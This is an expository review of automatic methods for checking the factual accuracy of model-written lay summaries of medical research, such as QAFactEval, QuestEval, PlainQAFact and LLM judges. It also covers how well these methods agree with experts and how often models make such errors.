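Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, start from the idea that a question should get similar answers from a summary and its source if the two agree. Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, compared ways of carrying out each step and combined the best ones into a metric:

1. Pick phrases from the summary to serve as answers.
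2. Generate a question for each answer.
3. Discard questions that the summary itself cannot answer.
4. Answer the remaining questions from the source.
5. Compare each pair of answers and average the scores.

For the comparison, QAFactEval uses LERC, a program that grades answers to reading comprehension questions from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect). Here are four questions that such a metric might generate from the summary of drug A:

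| Answer from the summary | Question | Answer from the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| "12 weeks" | How long did people take drug A or a dummy pill? | "12 weeks" |
| "a dummy pill" | What did people take if they did not take drug A? | "placebo" |
| "knee pain" | What does drug A ease? | "Pain" |
| "your doctor" | Whom should you ask for drug A? | None |

The first pair of answers matches, and the last shows that the advice has no basis in the abstract. The check fails on the third. The question "What does drug A ease?" is worded as if drug A eases something, and "pain" is the natural answer, so the sentence that misreports the trial's main finding gets a good score. According to *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), the answers in such metrics are names and key phrases. A question about a noun can easily miss an overstatement, which often lies in the verb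 or in a missing "may".

Lay summaries replace technical terms on purpose, so it matters how the last step compares answers, as the "dummy pill" pair shows. According to Joseph and colleagues, the metric QuestEval scores two answers 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no words, so "a dummy pill" and "placebo" would get 0. LERC can in principle give credit for a synonym.

Fabbri and colleagues found that the performance of a question-answering check depended most on how the program generates questions and filters out unanswerable ones. Adding an entailment check improved the results further, since the two methods provide partly different information. Wang and colleagues point out that a person can also read the questions and answers to see which words caused a low score. A SummaC score, such as 0.02 for a sentence, doesn't show which words lowered it.

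#### Asking questions in both directions

*QuestEval* (2021) introduced a metric that can also detect omissions. It generates one set of questions from the summary, as QAFactEval does, and another from the source. The program that answers the questions can return "unanswerable", which is essential for the second set because a summary leaves out much of the source.

As *QFS-Composer* (2026) explains, a separate component gives each source question a weight for its importance. The metric then calculates how much of the important content the summary covers, which is called recall:

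> recall = Σ (weight of question × probability that the summary answers it) / Σ (weight of question)

Suppose the program generates three questions from the abstract of drug A, again with invented figures:

| Question | Weight | Probability that the summary answers it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did people take drug A? | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| How much did pain fall with drug A? | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| How many people on drug A had nausea? | 0.6 | 0.05 |

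Recall is (0.475 + 0.09 + 0.03) / 2.0, or about 0.30. If the summary reported the nausea and the last probability rose to 0.95, recall would be 0.57. Unlike SummaC, QuestEval therefore penalises this omission. The size of the penalty depends on the weight, and a program may give a side effect less weight than a patient would.

### Language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that rates another model's summary. The simplest kind gives a direct rating. For example, You and Guo prompted Llama 3.1 to rate a sentence or summary from 0 to 100 for its factuality compared with the abstract, and to output only the number. If the judge gave sentence 1 of the drug A summary a 30, a reader couldn't tell whether it had classed the explanation as false or merely hadn't found it in the abstract.

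Joseph and colleagues prompted their judges with more specific questions, modelled on those that the medical students had answered for FactPICO. Each prompt defined one element of the trial, such as the comparator, described four levels from accurate to missing, and asked for a rating and a reason. The scale was the reverse of the students', with 1 for accurate and 4 for missing. Llama-2 misapplied this scale, giving a 4 to a summary whose description of the population it had just called accurate and sufficiently detailed.

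Other mistakes can be seen in the written reasons but not in the ratings alone. GPT-4 rated one summary's description of the population as accurate, although it wrote that the summary had left out that the patients were adults, adding that "this doesn't seem to be crucial information". A medical student had noted the missing demographics. Mistral, a smaller model, gave a long and correct account of a trial's population, but it was describing the abstract, and the summary did not clearly mention the population.

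#### Extracting the findings before comparing them

Joseph and colleagues also tried a two-step method. GPT-4 first extracted direct quotations for each PICO element from the abstract and the summary. It then received only these quotations, with the same rating scale. For the results, GPT-4 had to search only the summary, because annotators had already marked the relevant passages in the abstracts.

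Applied to drug A, the method might produce this:

| Element | Abstract | Summary | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | "120 adults with knee osteoarthritis" | "120 people" | Critical descriptor missing |
| Comparator | "placebo" | "a dummy pill" | Accurate |
| Result for pain | "difference 0.5, 95% interval -0.1 to 1.1" | "Drug A eases knee pain" | Inaccurate |
| Result for nausea | "7 people on drug A and 3 on placebo" | None | Missing |

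Of the methods so far, this one is best suited to detecting the two most important errors in the summary, the overstated benefit and the failure to mention nausea. It compares the claim about pain with the actual result, and it starts from a list of what the abstract reports, so it can detect that nausea is missing. But a mistake in the first step carries over to the second. If GPT-4 failed to recognise "a dummy pill" as the comparator, it would then rate the comparator as missing.

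The method also does not check the claim that NSAIDs kill nerves, because that sentence does not describe any element of the trial. Joseph and colleagues left checking added information to future work.

### PlainQAFact

You and Guo designed PlainQAFact to check added explanations as well. It is a question-answering metric that searches medical reference works when a sentence goes beyond the abstract. For "NSAIDs work by killing the nerves that carry pain", it would work roughly as follows:

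1. **Classify the sentence.** A small language model, which You and Guo trained on the labels in PlainFact, decides whether the sentence rewords the abstract or adds an explanation. Here it should choose "explanation".
2. **Retrieve evidence.** A medical search program finds the three most relevant passages in 18 textbooks and in StatPearls, a collection of reference articles for clinicians. The metric skips this step for rewordings.
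3. **Pick an answer.** Llama 3.1 extracts key phrases from the sentence, such as "nerves".
4. **Generate and filter questions.** One model writes a question such as "NSAIDs work by killing what?", and another removes questions that the summary can't answer.
5. **Answer from the evidence.** A further model looks for the answer in the abstract and the retrieved passages. It might return "prostaglandins" from a passage on how NSAIDs work.
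6. **Compare the answers.** BERTScore measures how similar "nerves" and "prostaglandins" are. The similarity should be low.

The outcome depends heavily on the third step. If Llama 3.1 picked "NSAIDs" instead of "nerves", the question would be "What works by killing the nerves that carry pain?". The answering model might well return "NSAIDs", and the false sentence would then get a perfect match.

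The overall score combines the average for the rewordings with the average for the explanations:

> PlainQAFact = (average for rewordings × number of rewordings + average for explanations × number of explanations) / number of sentences

Suppose the two sentences about the trial score 0.9 and 0.8, and the other three score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The group averages are 0.85 and 0.4, and the total is (0.85 × 2 + 0.4 × 3) / 5, or 0.58. Weighting each group by its number of sentences always gives the plain average of all the scores, so the classifier affects the total only by determining which texts the program searches.

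#### Where it goes wrong

The classifier labelled 77% of the sentences in its test set correctly. When it mislabels an explanation as a rewording, PlainQAFact checks the explanation against an abstract that doesn't contain it.

Retrieval can also return the wrong passage. One Cochrane summary described a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square that goes on the skin. For the question about what kind of square it was, the program retrieved a passage about dressing a skin graft and answered "Nonstick dressing Petrolatum-infused gauze strip", so the true description got a low score.

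PlainQAFact can miss wrong numbers. One model-written summary cut off a range of values, so that the sentence ended in "0.86-0.97 and 0." Llama 3.1 extracted the word "physicians" from this sentence instead of the numbers. The question was therefore about physicians, the answers matched, and the metric missed the error. This weakness, which You and Guo acknowledge, is serious for summaries of trials. If a summary of the drug A trial incorrectly reported 1,200 participants, PlainQAFact would detect the error only if it included a question about that number.

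#### What retrieval and sentence-by-sentence scoring contribute

In an ablation study, You and Guo tested the parts of PlainQAFact by removing or replacing them one at a time. They used the 200 human-written summaries in PlainFact and 200 perturbed versions, in which GPT-4o had put an error into each sentence. The table gives the AUC, the percent chance that the metric scores a randomly chosen correct summary higher than a randomly chosen perturbed one, where guessing would give 50.

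| Version of the metric | AUC |
|---|---|
| Complete | 96.4 |
| Abstract only, without retrieval | 94.3 |
| Textbooks and StatPearls, without the abstract | 94.8 |
| Retrieval for every sentence, without the classifier | 93.2 |
| Whole summaries instead of single sentences | 84.7 |

Retrieval adds only about two points overall, but it helps more with added explanations, the sentences it is meant for. When You and Guo tested only these explanations, the AUC was 72.7 with the abstract alone, 75.4 with the two reference collections alone, and 81.0 with all three. For rewordings, the abstract alone gave 94.8. The abstract helps even with explanations, perhaps because many of them mix new information with something from the study.

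Searching the reference works for every sentence made the metric perform worse than not searching them at all. You and Guo take this as support for using a classifier, which is plausible because irrelevant passages add more wrong answers. But the classifier had been trained on most of the PlainFact sentences used in this test, so its advantage would probably be smaller on new summaries.

Scoring sentence by sentence made the largest difference. You and Guo suggest that a whole summary provides so much context that a single wrong detail is easily missed. A whole summary also usually contains both rewordings and explanations, so no single label fits it, which may be another cause.

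All of these AUCs come from an easy test. Every sentence in a perturbed summary was supposed to be wrong, while a real summary may contain one false sentence among ten good ones.

PlainQAFact took about 30 seconds per summary on You and Guo's hardware. A direct rating by GPT-4o took about 2 seconds and cost about one cent. PlainQAFact is slower, but it lets a user inspect the questions, answers and retrieved passages.

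### Checking single claims against PubMed

The pipeline that Chan and colleagues built for *RELAY* in 2026 also separates rewordings from explanations, but it uses language models for every judgement and generates no questions. GPT-4o-mini splits the summary into atomic claims and labels each as a simplification (a restatement of the abstract) or an explanation. GPT-5.2 then compares the simplifications with the abstract. For each explanation, a search program retrieves five snippets from PubMed, and GPT-5.2 decides whether they support the claim. Full support scores 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. The two groups get separate averages:

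> faithfulness = sum of scores for simplifications / number of simplifications
>
> factuality = sum of scores for explanations / number of explanations

Neither average is simply the share of supported claims, because a partly supported claim gets half a point. A factuality of 0.5 could mean that PubMed fully supported half the claims and none of the rest, or partly supported all of them.

The sorting step affects these scores more than one might expect. Chan and colleagues' prompt defines a simplification as a claim that the abstract explicitly supports, and lists "stronger wording" as a sign of an explanation. The faithfulness score therefore covers mostly claims that a model has already judged to be supported, so a high score is partly a result of the sorting.

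The summary of drug A contains seven atomic claims, three of them in sentence 2. If GPT-4o-mini follows its instructions, it will label those three as simplifications and the other four as explanations. The scores might then be:

| Claim | Label | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 people took part | Simplification | Abstract | 1 |
| They took drug A or a dummy pill | Simplification | Abstract | 1 |
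| They did so for 12 weeks | Simplification | Abstract | 1 |
| Osteoarthritis wears down the cushioning in the knee | Explanation | PubMed | 1 |
| NSAIDs kill the nerves that carry pain | Explanation | PubMed | 0 |
| Drug A eases knee pain | Explanation | PubMed | 0.5 |
| People with knee pain should ask for drug A | Explanation | PubMed | 0 |

The summary scores 3/3, or 1.0, for faithfulness, although it misreports the trial's main result. The claim about pain counts towards factuality, which is 1.5/4, or about 0.38. That claim gets half a point because PubMed contains trials in which other NSAIDs relieved pain. It could get a full point if drug A itself had relieved pain in another trial.

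If GPT-4o-mini had labelled the same claim as a simplification, GPT-5.2 would have compared it with the abstract. The instructions for that step list "too strong" claims as an example of partial support, so faithfulness would probably have been 3.5/4, or 0.88. Whether the overstatement lowers the faithfulness score therefore depends on one uncertain label.

#### Why an unsupported explanation may still be true

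PubMed contains tens of millions of records, but the judge receives only five snippets, so a score of zero means only that those five did not support the claim. The search program may have missed a better snippet, or PubMed may contain no sentence that states the fact plainly. Abstracts seldom explain what their readers already know, so the most familiar explanations may be the hardest to find there. A medical dictionary might be a better place to check them.

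Chan and colleagues also give the same lowest label, 0, to claims that the snippets do not support and claims that they contradict. "A placebo has no active ingredient" could get a 0 because the search returned five trials that used a placebo without defining it. The claim about nerves could get a 0 because a snippet contained an explanation of how NSAIDs work that contradicted it. Separate labels for "contradicted" and "not found" would let a human reviewer begin with the claims that are probably false.

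A score of 1 doesn't prove that a claim is correct, because the supporting snippet may come from an abstract that presents its results too favorably or from a study of different patients. PlainQAFact avoids some of these problems by searching textbooks, which are more likely to state basic facts and less likely to promote a single trial. However, textbooks cover recent treatments less well.

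## How well automatic checks agree with experts

An automatic check can replace experts only if its results roughly match theirs. Several metrics are nearly perfect at recognising summaries with deliberately inserted errors, but on text written by models, the same metrics miss many errors, flag many correct sentences, or both.

### How researchers test a metric

Suppose that experts rate four summaries for accuracy from 1 to 4, and a metric scores the same four:

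| Summary | Experts | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.6 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 |

A rank correlation measures how closely a metric's ranking of the summaries matches the experts' ranking. One common version, Kendall's tau, compares the summaries pair by pair. Suppose the two rankings of four summaries, A to D, differ only in the order of B and C. They match on five of the six pairs and differ on one, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

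AUC needs only a division into correct and faulty summaries. If A and B are correct and C and D are faulty, there are four ways to pair a correct summary with a faulty one. The correct one has the higher score in three of the four, so the AUC is 75.

Neither figure depends on a cut-off, but anyone using the metric has to choose one. With a cut-off of 0.55, the metric would flag B, which is correct, and pass C, which is faulty. Researchers usually report kappa when they test such yes-or-no verdicts.

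### Ranking models and finding faulty summaries

A metric can help to decide which model writes the most accurate summaries, or whether one particular summary is accurate enough to publish. Ranking models is easier, because mistakes in individual scores partly cancel out in an average. Joseph and colleagues tested both uses on FactPICO. The middle columns show the average score for each model's summaries, and the last shows how well the scores of individual summaries matched the medical students' average marks:

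| Rated by | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 3.53 | 3.33 | 3.00 | |
| GPT-4 as judge | 3.61 | 3.53 | 3.15 | 0.475 |
| GPT-4, extracting the findings first | 3.28 | 2.89 | 2.61 | 0.474 |
| QuestEval | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.290 |
| QAFactEval | 3.68 | 1.98 | 1.89 | 0.289 |
| AlignScore | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.244 |
| DAE | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.152 |
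| Llama-2 as judge | 3.38 | 3.23 | 3.13 | 0.055 |
| Mistral as judge | 3.62 | 3.30 | 3.45 | 0.047 |

Llama-2 ranked the three models correctly, although its ratings of individual summaries were almost unrelated to the students' marks. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would be correct about one time in six.

QAFactEval also ranked the models in the right order, but it seems to reward copying more than accuracy. Its average drops by 1.70 points between Alpaca, which mostly copied from the abstracts, and GPT-4, but by only 0.08 between GPT-4 and Llama-2, where the students found the larger drop. If the correlations pool the summaries of all three models, as they appear to, some of the 0.289 correlation may reflect the difference between copied and reworded text.

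Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.290 means that QuestEval put about 65 in 100 pairs of summaries in the same order as the students did, and GPT-4's tau of 0.475 means about 74 in 100. Both are clearly better than guessing, but neither is good enough to judge a single summary. GPT-4 often gave inaccurate summaries high ratings, while QuestEval gave low scores to good ones.

Joseph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is a little unfair to the older metrics, because those metrics score a text as a whole, while the students marked particular elements of the trial. The comparison also leaves out added explanations, so GPT-4's 0.475 doesn't show how well it would detect false ones.

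### Tests with deliberate errors

Researchers can test metrics without paying experts to mark summaries. They add errors to the summaries themselves, so they know which version contains them.

Guo, August and colleagues built *APPLS*, a test of this kind for lay summaries, in 2024. According to You and Guo, it changes human-written lay summaries by fixed rules. To test faithfulness, the rules swap a number, a name or a verb, replace a word with its opposite or a more general term, or negate part of the sentence. To swap a disease or a virus, a program picks a related term from a large medical vocabulary, preferring one that contradicts the original but still reads fluently. You and Guo cite *APPLS* as evidence that question-answering metrics work better than other kinds, and that prompted language models have limited sensitivity to factual errors.

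They also object that rules can produce incoherent or implausible text. For PlainFact, they therefore had GPT-4o make the same five kinds of change. In the example they gave it, a sentence calling the skin patch and the vaginal ring "two methods of birth control" becomes one calling them five methods. The table shows how often each metric scored a correct text above a faulty one, first on these summaries and then on text from FareBio, which models wrote:

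| Metric | AUC, deliberate errors (PlainFact) | AUC, model-written text (FareBio) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 99.2 | 75.7 |
| PlainQAFact | 96.4 | 66.1 |
| QAFactEval | 96.4 | 81.6 |
| AlignScore | 92.5 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| SummaC | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| QuestEval | 70.1 | 86.4 |
| DAE | 51.7 | 53.4 |

On PlainFact, PlainQAFact only ties with QAFactEval, which doesn't use medical reference works, and GPT-4o beats both. GPT-4o generated the errors in PlainFact, which may make them easier for it to detect. But that can't be the main reason for its lead, because it still scored 98.4 on a second set of summaries, CELLS, when a program created the errors by swapping medical terms.

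Other metrics were more sensitive to whether GPT-4o or the program made the errors. On CELLS, AlignScore's AUC fell from 89.6 with GPT-4o's errors to 75.9 with the program's, and Llama 3.1's fell from 83.4 to 65.7. The AUC from a test with deliberate errors therefore depends partly on the errors used.

These errors also differ from the ones that matter most in lay summaries. None of the five instructions is to drop a "may", turn an association into a cause, or leave out a side effect. A metric could score 100 on such a test and still miss an overstatement such as "Drug A eases knee pain".

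### What happens on model-written text

On FareBio, the order of the metrics changes almost completely. QuestEval rises from second last to first, and PlainQAFact falls from joint second to second last.

FareBio contains 175 summaries by seven models, with doctors' labels for every sentence. You and Guo separated the true sentences in each summary from the false ones, counting true additions as true. This produced 174 texts with only true sentences and 33 with only false ones. (Their appendix says they labelled whole summaries, but these 207 texts outnumber the 175 summaries.) Separating the sentences makes the test easier than real use, where a false sentence usually appears among true ones.

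It may also favour QuestEval. Fewer than 5% of the sentences were false, so the 33 false texts can't have averaged much more than two sentences each. QuestEval measures how many questions about the source can be answered using the summary, so a two-sentence text will score low even if it is true.

#### Are the labels to blame?

You and Guo argue that PlainQAFact scored low partly because of FareBio's labels. The doctors checked whether the source supported each sentence, but not whether the supported sentences were true. The set is also unbalanced, with 33 false texts and 174 true ones, and the two doctors agreed only moderately. You and Guo examined 324 sentences, found 109 errors and attributed 52 of them to wrong labels. Most of those 52 were sentences they considered false and FareBio treated as true.

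The estimate for PlainQAFact is very uncertain because it is based on only 33 false texts. Its 99% interval runs from 48.8 to 82.1, so PlainQAFact might be no better than guessing on this material, or about as good as most of its rivals. But even the top of that interval is far below 96.4.

The imbalance between the two kinds of text explains the wide interval but not the low score, because AUC compares pairs of texts, one of each kind, and does not depend on how many of each there are. Wrong labels probably don't explain the low score either, because they should lower the score of every good metric, and five of the other seven scored between 81 and 86 on the same labels.

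PlainQAFact's developers also produced the count of wrong labels, which covers cases where the metric and the label disagreed. A similar search among cases where the two agreed might have found wrong labels that made the metric look more accurate than it was. Even without the 52 disputed sentences, 57 errors remain among 272 sentences, or about one in five. The most common error was failing to pick out a number for checking.

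#### True and false explanations

PlainQAFact did better on explanations that go beyond the source, which it was built to check. It ranked first when You and Guo compared FareBio's true explanations of this kind with the 33 false texts. However, AlignScore ranked first on a similar test with FactPICO, and neither test found statistically significant differences between the metrics.

They also tested how removing explanations affects the older metrics' scores. From 88 FactPICO summaries whose additions were all true, they deleted the sentences containing those additions one after another. If a metric doesn't penalize true explanations, its score should barely change, but QAFactEval's score rose by 6.0%, AlignScore's by 4.9% and SummaC's by 1.9%. All three scores also rose when You and Guo deleted false additions from 60 other summaries, so true and false explanations apparently affect these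 metrics in much the same way.

### How many of the flags are right

Fang and colleagues tested how well automatic checks identify the sentences a person should review before publication. They compared the checks' yes-or-no labels for FareBio's 1,445 sentences with the doctors' labels. The highest kappa was 0.35, for Claude 3, compared with 0.48 between the two doctors.

Kappa doesn't tell a reviewer how much work a check would save. That can be worked out from three other figures: 11% of the sentences were unfaithful, Claude 3 flagged 9% of all sentences, and it found 38% of the unfaithful ones. In 1,000 sentences:

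1. 110 are unfaithful.
2. Claude 3 finds 38% of these, or about 42, and misses 68.
3. It flags 90 sentences in total, so 48 of its flags are false alarms.
4. Just under half of its flags (42 of 90) are right.

The same calculation for other checks gives the following, with small errors from rounding:

| Check | Kappa | Flags per 1,000 | Right | Unfaithful sentences missed | Share of flags that are right |
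|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 0.35 | 90 | 42 | 68 | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 | 120 | 44 | 66 | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.19 | 40 | 19 | 91 | 47% |
| AlignScore | 0.16 | 80 | 23 | 87 | 29% |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.13 | 600 | 105 | 5 | 17% |
| QAFactEval | 0.11 | 610 | 100 | 10 | 16% |
| QuestEval | 0.01 | 970 | 109 | 1 | 11% |
| Calling every sentence faithful | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 110 | |

Calling every sentence faithful would match the doctors' labels 89% of the time, exactly as often as Claude 3 did, and would find nothing.

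QAFactEval detects nine in ten unfaithful sentences, but only about one in six of the sentences it flags is actually unfaithful. A reviewer who read only the flagged sentences would still have to read 61% of the text. QuestEval had the best AUC on FareBio in You and Guo's test, but it flags nearly every sentence. This is possible because AUC does not depend on the cut-off, which can be set so strictly that almost no sentence passes.

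Claude 3 wrongly flags only about 5% of faithful sentences, but more than half its flags are wrong because faithful sentences outnumber unfaithful ones eight to one. This base-rate problem gets worse as the summaries get better. If a newer model wrote only 20 unfaithful sentences in 1,000 and Claude 3's error rates stayed the same, it would flag about 8 of the 20 along with 53 faithful sentences, so only about one flag in eight would be right.

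A flag that is correct in this sense may still be of little use. Fang and colleagues counted every sentence without support in the source as unfaithful, even if it was a true explanation, and such explanations were common for most of the models. Some of Claude 3's 42 correct flags would therefore be on sentences that should stay in the summary.

Fang and colleagues also asked the judges to quote the source sentences that supported each verdict. When asked for quotes, Claude 3 flagged 4% of the sentences instead of 9%. Roughly two thirds of those flags were correct, but it now missed three quarters of the unfaithful sentences. The request raised kappa for Gemini 1.5 and Llama-3 and lowered it for GPT-4 and Claude 3.

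### A newer judge

Those judges date from 2024 or earlier. Chan and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, the judge in their 2026 study, on 77 claims that three medical annotators had labelled independently. GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority of the annotators on 70 claims (90.9%). It agreed with individual annotators (87% to 92%) about as often as they agreed with each other (86% to 90%).

The measured rate of agreement is imprecise because it is based on only 77 claims. If these were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 96%. Even 82% would be respectable, but it would mean that GPT-5.2 disagrees with the experts on nearly one claim in five.

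A bigger problem is that Chan and colleagues report only percentage agreement, not how many of the 77 claims the annotators considered unsupported. If there were 7, a judge that approved every claim would also have scored 90.9%, but if there were 30, the result would be impressive. Without that number or a kappa, readers cannot work out what share of the errors GPT-5.2 finds, as they can for older judges from the FareBio figures.

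A model that agrees well with experts on one question may agree less on another. Chan and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 judge whether summaries reinforced biased views of protected groups, such as ethnic minorities, and it matched the majority of four medical annotators on only 60% of the summaries. The annotators also disagreed among themselves on this question, with agreement between pairs ranging from 40% to 100%.

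### Can a judge's reasons be trusted?

Many LLM judges explain their verdicts, which should make mistakes easier to catch. Joseph and colleagues found that the reasons models gave on FactPICO were mostly dissimilar to those of the medical students. GPT-4's reasons usually made sense, but some excused critical errors. Alpaca rarely gave reasons for its ratings of the population, intervention, comparator and outcome.

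Quoted evidence is easier to check than an explanation because a reviewer can look for the quotation in the source. In the test by Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 found 76% of the source sentences that the doctors had highlighted as support. It found more for summaries that stayed close to the source (85%) than for freely reworded ones (72%). Most good lay summaries are freely reworded. Some of the judges' other quotations were irrelevant. Sometimes the judge quoted the summary sentence it was checking as evidence for that same sentence, which would make any claim look supported.

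### Do judges favour their own summaries?

Researchers often use the same model to write summaries and to judge them, so a bias towards its own summaries could distort their results. Joseph and colleagues saw no such bias on FactPICO, where GPT-4 and the students both rated Alpaca's summaries above GPT-4's.

When GPT-4 scored the summaries directly, it rated its own an average of 0.20 points higher than the students did, Llama-2's 0.15 points higher and Alpaca's 0.08 points higher, which could be a sign of slight favouritism. But when it extracted the findings first, it gave all three models lower scores than the students did, and the gap was largest for its own summaries.

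The FareBio paper contradicts itself on whether judges favour their own summaries. Fang and colleagues report this tendency in the introduction but find "no strong evidence" of it in the results. The results are more reliable because they describe the actual comparison. That comparison only counted how many sentences each judge called faithful, so a judge that rated its own summaries highly might simply have written more faithful ones. The wording of the prompt also affected the ratings.

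It is unclear whether newer models favour their own summaries when they act as judges. In a study by Chan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 judged summaries written by five models, including itself. Among summaries that were not personalised, it rated its own as the most faithful but GPT-4o's as the most factual. Chan and colleagues do not report whether the annotators agreed with GPT-5.2 as often about claims in its own summaries as about claims in other models' summaries.

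### What competitions reward

Weak metrics matter most when they are used to rank systems. In BioLaySumm, a yearly competition, teams build systems that turn a full biomedical article into a short lay summary. The 2024 competition ranked systems by relevance, readability and factuality, and measured factuality with AlignScore and SummaC.

Such a ranking may well separate good systems from bad ones, since ranking systems is the easier use of a metric, but it could reward the wrong things when systems are of similar quality. On FareBio, AlignScore missed about four in five unfaithful sentences, and SummaC-Conv flagged 60% of all sentences. Both scores rose when You and Guo deleted true explanations. A team could therefore gain points for factuality by copying more and explaining less, the opposite of what a lay reader needs. The readability scores discourage this, but they don't measure whether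 an explanation is true.

The organisers of another competition gave up on automatic scores for this kind of task. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which systems rewrote medical abstracts sentence by sentence. In 2023, the organisers obtained four human rewrites of each of 400 abstracts so that metrics such as ROUGE could compare the systems' output with several good versions. Experts in science writing also rated a sample of the output.

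Scores based on shared words mostly agreed poorly with the experts, even with four reference versions to compare against. One team's system had a ROUGE-L of 0.56, and experts rated its accuracy 75 out of 100. A language model that the organisers prompted themselves had a lower ROUGE-L, 0.47, but an accuracy rating of 95. BERTScore agreed with the experts much better, although Ondov and colleagues warn that a small change in similarity can accompany a large change in what a patient understands.

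In 2024 the task's organizers paid experts to rate the output of all 19 submitted systems for all 400 abstracts, instead of paying for new human rewrites.

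## How often models make these errors

Because automatic checks are unreliable, the most reliable error rates come from experts reading the summaries. Doctors who did this in 2024 found unsupported statements in 3 to 17% of sentences and 16 to 72% of summaries, depending on the system. Most of these statements were true. Fewer than 5% of any system's sentences were both unsupported and false.

### What doctors found in FareBio

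These figures come from FareBio. Fang and colleagues took 25 articles at random from those in PubMed. One was a case report on an 89-year-old woman with a strangulated hernia, another evaluated an online platform for training optometrists, and a third concerned a watercress farm. Seven systems summarised every article, which gave 175 summaries:

- GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3 8B, all current in 2024
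- Flan-T5, an older open model from Google
- versions of Llama-3 and Flan-T5 with extra training on PLOS articles and their lay summaries

Two doctors compared the 1,445 sentences with the text the models had received, which was the title, authors, abstract and first section of each article. They highlighted any part of a sentence that this text did not support and recorded whether it was nevertheless true. The work took about 110 hours, or four and a half minutes per sentence, which helps to explain why such datasets are small.

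| | Share of sentences | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Not supported by the source | 3% to 17%, depending on the system | 16% to 72%, depending on the system |
| Neither supported nor true | Under 5% for every system | At least 8% for every system |

Across all seven systems, 11% of sentences lacked support, and more than half of those were true. Unlike the others, the two Flan-T5 systems added few true explanations, probably because they took much of their wording from the articles.

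The table gives no upper limit on how many summaries contain a false statement. In later work with the same data, You and Guo found false sentences in 33 of the 175 summaries, which suggests an average of 19%.

All these rates are imprecise. Each system wrote only 25 summaries, so one summary more or less changes its rate by four percentage points. The doctors' agreement is also uncertain, because Fang and colleagues measured it on a training set of 34 sentences. The published figures (94% agreement and a kappa of 0.48) would be consistent with one doctor flagging one sentence and the other flagging three. If the doctors differed as much on the rest of the dataset, a system's rate would depend partly on who read its summaries.

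### From sentences to summaries

A system with few faulty sentences can still produce many faulty summaries, because one bad sentence is enough. If each sentence has a probability p of containing an error, it is free of errors with probability 1 − p. A summary of n sentences is free of errors only if all n of them are, so:

> share of summaries with at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

FareBio's summaries averaged just over eight sentences. The formula gives these results for summaries of eight sentences and for longer ones:

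| Faulty sentences (p) | Faulty summaries, 8 sentences each | Faulty summaries, 16 sentences each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 3% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% |
| 11% | 61% | 85% |
| 17% | 77% | 95% |

To keep errors out of 95% of eight-sentence summaries, a model could afford only about one faulty sentence in 156.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one sentence does not change the chance of an error in the next. Suppose that ten summaries of eight sentences each contain eight faulty sentences in total, so that p is 10%. The formula predicts that 57% of the summaries will be faulty, but the actual share could range from 10%, if all eight faulty sentences are in the same summary, to 80%, if each is in a different one.

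Both patterns are plausible in lay summaries. A model that gets wrong what a trial compared may repeat the mistake in several sentences, so distorted findings probably cluster. Explanations may be spread more evenly, because a lay summary often explains the disease once, near the beginning.

In FareBio, the lowest and highest error rates for whole summaries were 16% and 72%. These are slightly below the 22% and 77% that the formula gives for sentence error rates of 3% and 17%. The gap could be due to errors clustering in the same summaries, but it could also be due to differences in length, since the systems' summaries averaged from about six sentences to twelve.

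### Systems that rivalled human writers

In the PLABA competition, the best systems were about as accurate as people. Ondov and colleagues chose 40 health questions that a member of the public might ask and ten abstracts relevant to each. The systems rewrote the abstracts sentence by sentence, which is an easier test of omission than writing a lay summary because the text doesn't have to be shortened.

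In 2023, experts in science writing scored rewritten sentences −1, 0 or 1 on several questions, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. The accuracy score combined how much of the original information a sentence kept with whether its statements matched the abstract. The experts rated accuracy on only three sentences from each of 40 abstracts, the ones most relevant to the health question. The simplicity score, rather than the accuracy score, covered whether technical terms were explained correctly.

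In a second round, new raters scored the systems' output alongside four sets of human rewrites without knowing which were which. Members of the organising team wrote three of the sets, and professional science writers wrote the fourth.

| Writer | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted by the organisers | 97.7 | 91.5 |
| GPT-3.5, entered by a team | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| Human set 1 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
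| Human set 2 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Human set 3 | 95.5 | 90.7 |
| Human set 4 | 99.2 | 89.6 |
| Human average | 96.2 | 93.6 |

The organisers' system scored 1.4 points above the human average for accuracy, but this margin is too small to conclude that it is more accurate than people. Different raters gave the same system 94.9 in the first round, so changing the raters shifted its score by twice that margin.

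The scores are also not error rates. The organisers' system scored 96.6 on whether statements matched the abstract, which could mean that about 3.4% of the sentences got the lowest rating, or that 6.8% got the middle one.

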